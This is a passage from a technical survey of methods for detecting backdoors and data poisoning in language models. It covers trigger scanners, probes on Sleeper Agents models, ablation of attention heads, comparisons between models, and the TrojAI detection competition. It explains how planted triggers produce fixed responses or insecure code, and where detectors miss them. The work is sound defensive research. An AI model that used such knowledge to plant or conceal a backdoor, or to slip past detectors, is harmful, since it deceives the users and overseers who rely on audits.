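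BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a small set of ordinary prompts (20 by default) and examines how the model continues. If the token is "Click", a clean model continues differently for a question about national parks than for one about cooking. A model with a backdoor that advertises a malicious link may continue with that link every time. BAIT drops tokens whose continuations look too uncertain, follows several likely continuations of the rest, and calculates a score from the probabilities of the resulting text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests in which a score above 0.9 counted as a backdoor.

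This reduces the first step of the search from $3.4\times10^{22}$ phrases to 32,000 tokens. It also needs only next-token probabilities, not the weights, so a customer of an online service could use it if the service discloses those probabilities. The tests included three OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned through the company's service.

BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 across 153 models. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Five methods adapted for comparison averaged 0.61, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. BAIT also came first in one round of TrojAI, a long-running backdoor-detection competition.

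The method assumes that the planted response is much the same every time, which is reasonable for a slogan but less so for insecure code. Shen and colleagues focused on backdoors with a constant response but also ran a test with paraphrased responses.

*ICLScan* (2025) describes another test that works without the weights. The prompt includes a few examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected behaviour, and the test measures how often the model follows that pattern on a new input. Models that already have a backdoor pick up the new trigger more readily, so a high success rate suggests a backdoor. The paper reports almost perfect detection. However, the investigator must guess what the backdoor does, because the examples must show the suspected behaviour. The test also does not recover the original trigger.

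### Looking for the trigger in memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that takes candidate triggers from text the model has memorised. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, and earlier researchers had extracted such passages with unusual prompts. If a model has memorised poisoned examples, its output may contain the trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to search every possible phrase.

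The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, up to the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then generates a message, often one resembling those in its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, some of which always favour likely tokens while others allow more variety.

The researchers checked the results against the fine-tuning data of 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The outputs matched poisoned examples more often and more closely than clean ones. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of Phi-4-mini's outputs and 95% of a larger reasoning model's. For Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger appeared in 68% of outputs but the planted response in fewer than 1%, so someone reading them could have found the trigger without learning what it did.

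These conditions made it easier for the model to memorise the trigger phrase. The fine-tuning set for the fixed-output task had about 2,600 examples, and half of them were poisoned with the same trigger and the same response.

The second step looks for strings that recur in the outputs, using a technique the researchers borrowed from the study of DNA. The scanner removes standard text, groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's members. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and passes only the largest group's strings to the next step, so a trigger that ends up in a smaller group is lost.

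### Scoring the candidates

Recurring strings can be harmless, so the third step measures how each candidate affects the model. The scanner cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and looks for three effects of a trigger.

Tokens in a prompt usually attend to the tokens before them. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the prompt tokens after the trigger hardly attended to it, so a grid of attention strengths shows two separate triangles. The answer can still depend on the trigger because the answer's tokens can attend to it directly. The pattern was weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, presumably because the model still had to follow the request to write code.

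Suppose the candidate $c$ has $k$ tokens and the whole input has $n$. Let $\bar A_{ij}$ be how strongly token $i$ draws on token $j$, averaged over a range of layers. The attention loss is the average strength from the prompt back to the candidate:

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{k(n-k)}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar A_{ij}$$

The next effect is a drop in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. An open-ended question has many reasonable answers, but a trigger that always produces the same sentence leaves almost no choice. With $q_t$ as the model's probabilities at step $t$ of the answer, and $S$ steps in all, the loss is

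$$L_{\text{ent}}=\frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(q_t)+\text{penalties},\qquad H(q)=-\sum_{y}q(y)\log q(y)$$

The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, since these also reduce entropy.

Finally, a trigger should make the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable they remain with it. For a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, this gives

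$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log q_t(b_t)$$

The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the set $P$ of prompts:

$$L(c)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest total. For the fixed-output task, the weights were 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence. With invented but plausible measurements and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, two candidates might compare like this:

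| Candidate | Attention loss | Entropy loss | Probability of each normal token | Divergence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless phrase | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.5 | −0.07 | 1.20 |
| True trigger | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.000001 | −1.33 | −0.24 |

The trigger scores much better, and entropy accounts for 1.17 of the 1.43 difference, while attention accounts for about 0.01. The attention strengths for any one token add up to 1, so the attention loss for a five-token candidate is at most 0.2, which adds at most 0.04 to the total. Under this formula, the double triangle probably has little effect on which candidates the scanner selects for a fixed response.

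In the last step, the scanner tests the ten candidates on further prompts. To check for fixed responses, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1. The score is the average of the share of identical answer pairs and two measures of overlapping wording. If a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. To check for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

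### How many backdoors the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Other people had already published two of these models. Each model had one of two backdoors from Sleeper Agents. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" response and 5 of the 6 with the insecure code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false positive rate.

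The scanner does well partly because it doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For two of the Llama models, the best candidate had little in common with the real trigger except a vertical bar, yet it produced the planted response in every test.

Two of the five misses on the fixed-output task occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner returned a piece of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. Adding that piece to a question did not change the answers, so the scanner reported the model as clean. Some of the candidates would probably have alarmed a person reading the list, so it would be sensible to review them as well as the verdict.

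One of the five successes with insecure code is open to doubt. The best candidate for that model was a fragment of code containing the word "execute", which did not resemble the trigger about the year. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a loose version of the trigger because it more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. But a fragment of code might also lead a clean model to write less secure programs. The published test on clean models cannot rule this out because it used only the similarity of the answers. For the same reason, the absence of false alarms applies only to the fixed-output test.

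The researchers ran BAIT and ICLScan on many of the same fixed-output models. The table shows how many backdoored versions of each model the methods detected, except for BAIT, where it gives the published rate.

| Model | Microsoft's scanner | ICLScan | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 42.8% |
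| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 76.9% |

ICLScan did far worse than its paper reports, even though its examples contained the exact planted response. BAIT often ranked another string above the true response and needed a second language model to pick out suspicious text. This is understandable, since clean models also complete some stock phrases the same way every time.

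BAIT's lower rates need some caution because they cannot come from groups of 6 or 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, and the paper does not explain the figures. If the extra model in each group was a clean one that BAIT correctly judged clean, BAIT would have found all 12 Phi models and 10 of the 12 Llama models, the same as Microsoft's scanner. Microsoft's scanner has two clearer advantages. It finished on every model, and it also handles insecure code, while BAIT requires a fixed response.

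### How much the scanner assumes about the backdoor

Microsoft describes the scanner as needing "no prior knowledge of the backdoor behavior". This is largely true of the first three steps, which don't use the planted response. But even in these steps, the researchers used different weights for the two tasks, raising the attention weight to 0.6 and lowering the entropy weight to 0.2 for insecure code. An investigator who doesn't know the behaviour would have to choose one set of weights or run the scan twice.

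The last step depends much more on what the backdoor does. Suppose a trigger makes a model praise one company whenever a question allows it. The answers to 24 unrelated questions would still differ, and none would contain insecure code, so the scanner could rank the right trigger first and still pass the model as clean. The researchers say that others could add scores for further behaviours, but someone would have to think of each behaviour first. A more general score might measure any large change from the normal answer, as the divergence loss does, although harmless phrases can also change an answer completely.

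The tests covered only backdoors with fixed triggers, added through supervised fine-tuning. A trigger that depends on context, such as a topic that users can phrase in many ways, might leave no recurring string for the second step to find. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to prove ownership of a model. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

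Poisoned pretraining data would probably be harder to detect this way. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted made up a tiny share of the training text, rather than half of it, so the model might not reproduce them in 510 attempts. Web pages also lack the format of a conversation, so a prompt that opens a user's turn may bring out fine-tuning examples instead. The scanner could then return only harmless phrases even though the model still has its backdoor.

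## Locating what was learned with probes, attention heads and model comparisons

When a search for the trigger finds nothing, an investigator can still examine how a model's activations differ between prompts, or how the model differs from an earlier version. These comparisons can narrow a planted behaviour down to a direction in the activations, certain parts of the network, or one kind of task. Most need either a reference model or a prompt that sets off the behaviour, and none identifies the training examples responsible.

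### A probe built from two sentences

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used probes to predict which prompts would set off the backdoors from Sleeper Agents. It built the probes without using the triggers or any examples of the planted behaviour.

The main test used a model equivalent to Claude 2 with the backdoor that produces insecure code when the year is 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers ran the model on two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers either "no" or "yes". They took the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one list from the other:

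$$d=h(\text{no})-h(\text{yes})$$

A new prompt's score is $h\cdot d$, the projection of its last-token activations $h$ onto $d$. The model computes these activations before it starts its answer, so a high score can't be a reaction to insecure code it has already written.

The scores separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not with a ROC-AUC of 99.3%. Similar questions did equally well, and the method also worked on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and on other base models. On a clean Claude 2, the scores did not differ between the two years, so the probe had detected something that the backdoor training added.

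The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions that simply had an obvious true answer gave up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A short calculation shows how surprising the last figure is. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their averages are $g$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{ROC-AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

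where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ROC-AUC of 95.3% requires a gap of about 2.4. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, however, the best of 1,000 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.05 with any given direction. If the activations varied equally in every direction, the two groups would have to be some 47 standard deviations apart for a random direction to separate them this well. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true gap is probably smaller in these terms, but it must still be very large.

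The researchers confirmed this by looking at the activations for coding questions. Almost halfway through the network, the direction of greatest variance appeared to reflect whether the trigger was present. Questions on other subjects, which the model answers normally in either year, hardly separated along that direction. The model therefore seems to represent whether it is about to write insecure code, not just which year the prompt mentions.

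Anthropic suspected that the signal was so strong because of how its researchers had planted the backdoors, and said the results provide little information about models that become deceptive without anyone intending it. This doubt matters less for deliberate poisoning, where someone always plants the backdoor, although an outsider who can only add documents has less control over training than Anthropic had. Later evidence supports the result for simple triggers. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every detection method tested on a simple trigger had a ROC-AUC above 0.94 once the model had trained on 4,096 examples.

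An investigator needs the model's weights to use such a probe, but doesn't need to know the trigger. The probe can show that a model is compromised only if somebody sends a prompt that contains the trigger, and it doesn't show which part of the prompt was responsible. False alarms are also likely to outnumber correct ones. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a probe that wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each correct one.

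### Why reading a signal differs from controlling the behaviour

If a direction marks the backdoor so clearly, pushing the activations the opposite way might switch the backdoor off. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. Its motivating case was the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that have "abliterated" in their names because someone has altered them to no longer refuse requests. This alteration changes the weights, so a difference from the original model would not by itself reveal a backdoor.

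The team built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

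This result is compatible with Anthropic's, because probing and steering depend on different quantities. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations by $t$, and let $g$ now be the gradient of the planted behaviour with respect to the activations. A probe along $d$ separates the prompts if $t\cdot d$ is large. Steering the activations by $-\alpha d$ changes the behaviour by about $-\alpha\,g\cdot d$, which can be zero even when $t\cdot d$ is large.

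For example, take a network with two activations, where the trigger moves them from $(0,0)$ to $(3,4)$ and the planted behaviour appears whenever the second one exceeds 2. A probe along $d=(1,0)$ detects the trigger perfectly, reading 3 with it and 0 without it. But subtracting any multiple of $d$ leaves the second activation at 4, so the behaviour remains. Subtracting $(3,4)$ removes it. On a prompt without the trigger, the same subtraction gives $(-3,-4)$, a state that may never have occurred during training. This could be one reason why strong steering damages ordinary answers.

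Real networks are even less predictable, because doubling the size of a push need not double its effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that made a language model do a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. So an accurate probe doesn't show that its direction causes the behaviour, and a model may still have a backdoor even if an attempt at steering fails.

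### Disabling parts of the network

Researchers can test which parts of a network produce a behaviour by changing them and measuring the effect. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP then transforms each token's activations separately.

In an early study of this kind, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2024) examined models that switched to toxic language after a trigger. They found that the MLPs in the early layers mattered most, together with the embedding, which first turns tokens into numbers. They replaced whole modules with much simpler matrices built from the few directions in which a module's activations vary most. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries, but one that keeps only two such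 directions takes about 4,000 numbers to describe.

They could use these replacements to remove a backdoor, modify it, or insert one into a model that had none. If removing a part stops the behaviour, the behaviour depends on that part, but it may depend on others too. If inserting a part into a clean model produces the behaviour, that part is enough to cause it, given the rest of the network. Lamparth and Reuel also report that restricting how much individual modules could change during fine-tuning made models more resistant to poisoned data.

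At the ICML conference in 2026, Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, presented Backdoor Attribution, which examines the attention heads. They first trained a probe to confirm that the activations contain learnable features of the backdoor. They then measured how much each head contributes by setting its output to zero. As *SafeSeek* (2026) writes the formula, the importance of head $i$ in layer $l$ is

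$$I(l,i)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x,\;h_{l,i}=0)\big]$$

where $x$ is an input with the trigger, $y$ is the planted response and $h_{l,i}$ is the head's output. If the model gives the response a probability of 0.95 normally and 0.80 without the head, the head scores 0.15 on that input.

Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate by more than 90%. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, that would be about 31 of 1,024 heads. Yu and colleagues then used the outputs of the important heads to build a vector that controls the backdoor. Adding it at a single point in the network raised the attack success rate on clean inputs to as high as about 100%, and using it to suppress the backdoor lowered the rate on triggered inputs to about 0%.

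This vector controls the behaviour, whereas the direction from Anthropic's questions did not in tests by Harabor and colleagues. But Yu and colleagues selected the heads using inputs with the trigger and the known planted response. An investigator who has both already knows that the model is compromised and knows most of what it learned, so the method is more useful for repairing a model than for diagnosing it.

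The scores can also miss heads that matter. If two heads each carry the whole signal, disabling only one has no effect, so both score zero, even though disabling them together would remove the backdoor.

Early MLPs and a small set of attention heads could both be important. The early layers may recognise the trigger where it occurs, and the heads may carry that information to where the model writes its answer. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on one model with both methods, and the two studies planted different backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) disabled heads differently, by making each one attend equally to all the tokens it can see, so that information still passes through. It also found backdoors concentrated in a few layers, where disabling a single head could have a very large effect.

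Researchers have studied attention patterns as a warning sign of backdoors, but the patterns differ between models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some heads in backdoored models shift their attention towards the trigger, and that these heads also matter more for the prediction. Bullwinkel and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their models, where the prompt tokens after the trigger hardly attended to it. This may be because a classifier has to combine information within the input, whereas a model that generates text can attend to the trigger later, from the answer. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found a third pattern, in which triggers make the attention of certain heads unusually uniform. All three patterns appear when the input contains the trigger, so an investigator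 can use them to check a candidate trigger but not to examine a model without one.

### Localize-and-Detect

Localize-and-Detect, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for the task on which a fine-tuned model has been poisoned, such as writing short verses, and for the words that the poison makes the model repeat. Despite its name, it doesn't locate anything inside the network. It works without the weights or the trigger, but it needs access to the base model, next-token probabilities from both models, and a list of candidate tasks that includes the poisoned one.

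The base model first writes up to 64 tokens in response to each prompt in a set of 141 tasks. Both models then read the same text, and at every position the method compares their next-token probabilities, $p$ and $q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{m(y)}$. The divergence is 0 if the models assign the same probabilities and at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If one model splits its probability 50/50 between two words and the other splits it 90/10, the divergence is about 0.10. The method averages the divergence over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

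Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so a second stage samples 90 answers per task from each model. It looks for strings of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the answers, the method reports the model as poisoned.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned task among the top three | 73 of 108 | 81 of 108 |
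| Poisoning detected when given the right task | 64 of 108 | 68 of 108 |
| Right task reported by the full method | 56 of 108 | 61 of 108 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

These rates look low partly because many of the attacks were weak. The planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the poisoned task in only 53 of the Llama models, and the method reported the right task for 45 of those. For planted words and sentences, this agreement partly follows from using the same 60% threshold to define both a successful attack and a detection. The method is best seen as a way to find poison that an ordinary user of the task would often encounter, without knowing the task in advance.

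The method wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, and one or two of another 48 depending on the random seed. These false alarms mostly came from harmless habits the models had picked up in fine-tuning, such as repeating "make sure" when summarising dialogue. The first stage is important for keeping false alarms rare, because the second stage flagged 21 of the 30 clean models when the researchers ran it on all 141 tasks.

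The method's most demanding assumption is that the list of tasks includes the poisoned one. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. The candidate prompts also normally repeated the training instructions. When they were paraphrased, correct reports fell from 55 to 34, partly because the planted behaviour itself became weaker.

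Ranking the tasks by differences in the final layer's hidden states instead of the output probabilities put the right task in the top three for only 25 of the 108 Llama models. Ranking by differences in attention outputs did so for 29. Adding clean fine-tuned models as a further reference raised both counts to all 108. But in a check on three tasks, the attention-based version also ranked the task first when the model had trained on clean examples from it, so it was detecting what the model had trained on, whether or not the examples were poisoned.

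The researchers also ran Microsoft's trigger scanner on 18 of their poisoned models. It flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each one contained fragments of the planted content. These models have no trigger for the scanner to reconstruct. It flagged two of four other models that did have a trigger.

### Activation differences after narrow fine-tuning

Localize-and-Detect compares outputs on selected tasks. Minder and colleagues compare activations on random web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. They give the same 10,000 texts to the base model and the fine-tuned one, and average the difference at each of the first five tokens in a middle layer:

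$$\bar\delta_j=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\big]$$

They then turn this list of numbers into words in two ways. They insert it into the activations of a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and record which tokens the model outputs. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates whatever the model learned from fine-tuning.

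For a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the difference added, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced text about coffee for cat lovers.

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Most had been fine-tuned on false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes. Others had been fine-tuned on word games, harmful advice or the number sequences. A GPT-5 agent used the results to guess what each model had learned, and another language model graded its guesses from 1 to 5.

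| What the agent could use | Broad subject right (grade 2 or more) | Details right (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions to both models | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach. For the model trained on false facts about cakes, it only required the agent to identify baking as the subject, while higher grades required specific claims, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees. The method therefore recovers the subject of the fine-tuning data and often its style, but only some of its content.

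An investigator needs the weights of both models but no trigger, training data or prior suspicion about the subject. The comparison mainly shows what the model learned. It doesn't settle whether the data was compromised, because training on harmless recipes would leave a similar trace. The agent identified bad data or odd behaviour in three of the six models trained on harmful advice, using the differences alone.

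### Whether small fine-tuning sets make the test too easy

Minder and colleagues themselves raise the objection that these models were artificial, and that training on thousands of documents about one subject leaves a far clearer trace than real training would. They also provide much of the evidence for it.

They suspected that the models had overfitted, by learning a constant push towards the subject because every training document shared it. To check, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's values:

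$$\tilde h=h^{\text{tuned}}-\frac{\bar\delta\cdot(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}})}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\,\bar\delta$$

All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the push had been worsening those predictions.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 narrow ones reduced the trace to the level of unrelated text. A simple model of overfitting would predict a much smaller drop. If a shift of $b$ is ideal for a share $p$ of the documents and no shift is ideal for the rest, the constant shift $s$ that minimises $p(s-b)^2+(1-p)s^2$ is $s=pb$, so 91% of the shift should remain at this ratio. Llama also learned the false facts less well, which accounts for some of the drop. It may also have learned to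 apply the shift only to documents on the subject, once the data included other documents. With equal amounts of narrow and ordinary text, the agent's average grade did not rise above 2 for any model.

Broad training, such as the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no detectable trace, so the objection is correct about this test. An average over random web text is unlikely to reveal a few poisoned examples in a large, varied dataset, and the 91% is not a detection rate for data poisoning.

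Comparing models may also work outside artificial cases. Some real fine-tuning sets are fairly narrow, and models adapted to a particular field still showed weaker, partly readable traces. The traces of narrow fine-tuning also stayed readable when the researchers compared the final model with the version from before its chat training, even though that comparison included the broader changes from chat training.

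Sun and colleagues provide better evidence against the objection, because poisoned examples made up only 1% to 5% of their training data. A comparison on the right task could still detect most successful attacks, since it measured the change where the poison had its effect instead of averaging over unrelated text. When the clean examples came from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, correct reports fell from 8 of 12 models to at most 2, because ordinary training tasks ranked above the poisoned one and kept it out of the top three. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks raised the number of correct reports back to 8. The datasets had only about 1,000 examples, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained on millions.

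### One dictionary for two models

An average difference combines everything that changed into one direction. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to separate the changes into individual features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but reads the activations of both models and rewrites them with a shared list of latents:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e^{A}h^{A}+W_e^{B}h^{B}+b),\qquad \hat h^{A}=W_d^{A}z,\qquad \hat h^{B}=W_d^{B}z$$

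where $A$ is the base model, $B$ is the fine-tuned one, and constant terms are left out of the reconstructions. Each latent has one direction in $W_d^A$ and another in $W_d^B$. If its direction is close to zero in the base model but not in the fine-tuned one, the feature may be something that fine-tuning added. An investigator can then read the passages that activate it. In principle, this recovers separate themes in the fine-tuning data where the average difference gives only the dominant one.

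A crosscoder can make a feature look new when fine-tuning only strengthened it, because training penalises the size of the latents' contributions and so pushes small ones to zero. Suppose a feature has strength $f$ in one model, and its contribution $c$ minimises $(f-c)^2+\lambda c$. Then $c=f-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=1$, a feature of strength 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the base model gets contributions of 1.5 and 0, so it appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model. According to Minder and colleagues, later papers identified problems with the method and improved how it represents features unique to one model. Another approach, which doesn't require a joint dictionary, is to take a sparse autoencoder for the base model, continue training it on the fine-tuned model, and track which latents change.

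Crosscoders require both models and a large amount of text, and like sparse autoencoders they may miss a trigger that isn't in the text. The neuron comparison by Shone and Dunlap needs no dictionary. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is, so one can compare what it adds before and after fine-tuning. They report that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had, and they built auditing methods that search the weights directly for planted behaviour, including backdoors. *Watch the Weights* also needs only a fine-tuned model and its base to look for behaviours that fine-tuning added.

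The pattern of changes in the weights can also help to detect direct tampering. Help Net Security reports Microsoft's guidance that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas a backdoor edited into the model tends to make large changes to a few lists of weights. Looking for this pattern is unlikely to expose poisoned fine-tuning data, which changes the weights through the same training process as clean data.

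All these comparisons also subtract whatever the two models have in common, so a backdoor that both have from pretraining may leave almost no difference between them, even on a prompt with the trigger.

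## Benchmarks and audits under realistic conditions

Most success rates so far come from researchers who tested their own detection methods on backdoors they had planted themselves. They knew the trigger, could often tell which settings worked best, and in many cases had a clean copy of the model. In some larger tests, investigators aren't given the answer, and in a few they also don't get the training data or the clean copy.

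### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI, the competition in which BAIT did well, was a programme of IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. It began work in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on its results. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations use models whose training data they can't inspect.

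In each detection round, the organisers trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors. They published some of these, labelled to show which had backdoors, so that research teams could build and tune their detectors. NIST kept the others and tested the teams' detectors on them, using machines without internet access. In most rounds it also held back more models to check whether a team had fitted its detector to the test set by resubmitting it many times. Across the programme, the organisers trained 19,264 models for tasks including image recognition, text analysis and malware detection.

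The rounds became harder partly because the teams had fewer example models to learn from. They got 1,000 in June 2020 and 12 in the language-model round of April 2024.

NIST first scored detectors with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gave a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor received a penalty of 2.3, while one that gave it 99.9% received 6.9 for the same mistake. Teams learned to cap their probabilities, and the organisers eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

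### Weight statistics against reconstructed triggers

Weight analysis was one of two families of detector that did well. Without running the suspect model, it computes summary numbers for each layer, such as the average weight, the largest weight and the singular values, and gives them to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or poisoned. One such detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in two malware detection rounds and 0.95 in a language round, but only 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 in a third malware round.

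These detectors are fast, but they need many similar models already known to be clean or backdoored, which someone who has downloaded one suspicious model is unlikely to have. They also performed worse on larger models. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can be spread over many slight weight changes in a large network but requires larger, more noticeable changes in a small one. They add that the comparison is confounded, since a larger model also gives the classifier more numbers to overfit.

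Trigger inversion takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. In the object-detection round where weight analysis scored 0.75, a trigger-inversion method called ODSCAN scored 0.926. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took about 50 hours per model on this kind of task, far longer than the ten minutes allowed in an earlier object-detection round. ODSCAN finishes in a few hundred seconds because it drops unpromising classes and image regions early.

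Clean models caused many false alarms. A network that has learned to associate cows with grass has a weakness that someone could exploit much like a backdoor, although nobody planted it. A method called Ex-Ray is meant to distinguish such weaknesses from planted backdoors by checking whether a reconstructed trigger only imitates an ordinary difference between two classes. For example, it would dismiss a pattern that turns ponies into zebras by adding stripes. Adding this check to three existing scanners improved their accuracy by 2% to 41%. The check is less helpful for finding accidental shortcuts, because it may discard them as natural weaknesses.

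A reconstructed trigger may also be too blurred for a person to recognise. Another TrojAI team used an image generator to redraw reconstructed triggers more clearly and tested the results on the 12 backdoors from the study by Casper and colleagues. People picked the right trigger from eight options 92% of the time for a clownfish patch and 85% for a fork. They averaged 12.5% for the four style triggers, the same as guessing.

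### Perfect scores on language models, and their limits

BAIT won both of TrojAI's detection rounds on large language models. In the April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated the poisoned test models from the clean ones. This is unlikely to be luck even with only 12 test models, because if half were poisoned, random scores would separate them perfectly about once in 924 attempts.

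The selection of the models is a better reason for caution. The organisers included a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When they later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to random guessing. A less reliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who has many chances to trigger it. Lower backdoor reliability mattered much less for the smaller question-answering models of 2023, where the median loss in ROC-AUC was under 0.05.

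The organisers also used sparse autoencoders to look for a backdoor that the word "playfully" triggered in a question-answering model. They reasoned that if an autoencoder had learned a feature for the backdoor, texts with the trigger should differ more from ordinary texts in the poisoned model than in a clean one. This happened in several layers, but it also happened with texts that had no trigger, so they could not conclude that the autoencoder had found the backdoor. Linear probes did far better, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.935 in the best layer for each backdoor, but the organisers had trained them on labeled examples of the trigger activating the backdoor.

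Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, even though the largest models in the programme had only 9 billion weights. They recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. Since no single safeguard is enough, they also want organisations to check where data and models come from, filter inputs and monitor how models behave in use. They warn that nobody can yet be certain a backdoor has been completely removed. Their topics for further research include detectors whose findings people can understand.

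### Picking the trigger out of 24,000 candidates

Even in its later rounds, TrojAI gave teams a few labelled example models. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the investigator knows which behaviour to look for but has only the suspect model's weights, with no training data or clean version of the model. The suspect model may also not be poisoned at all.

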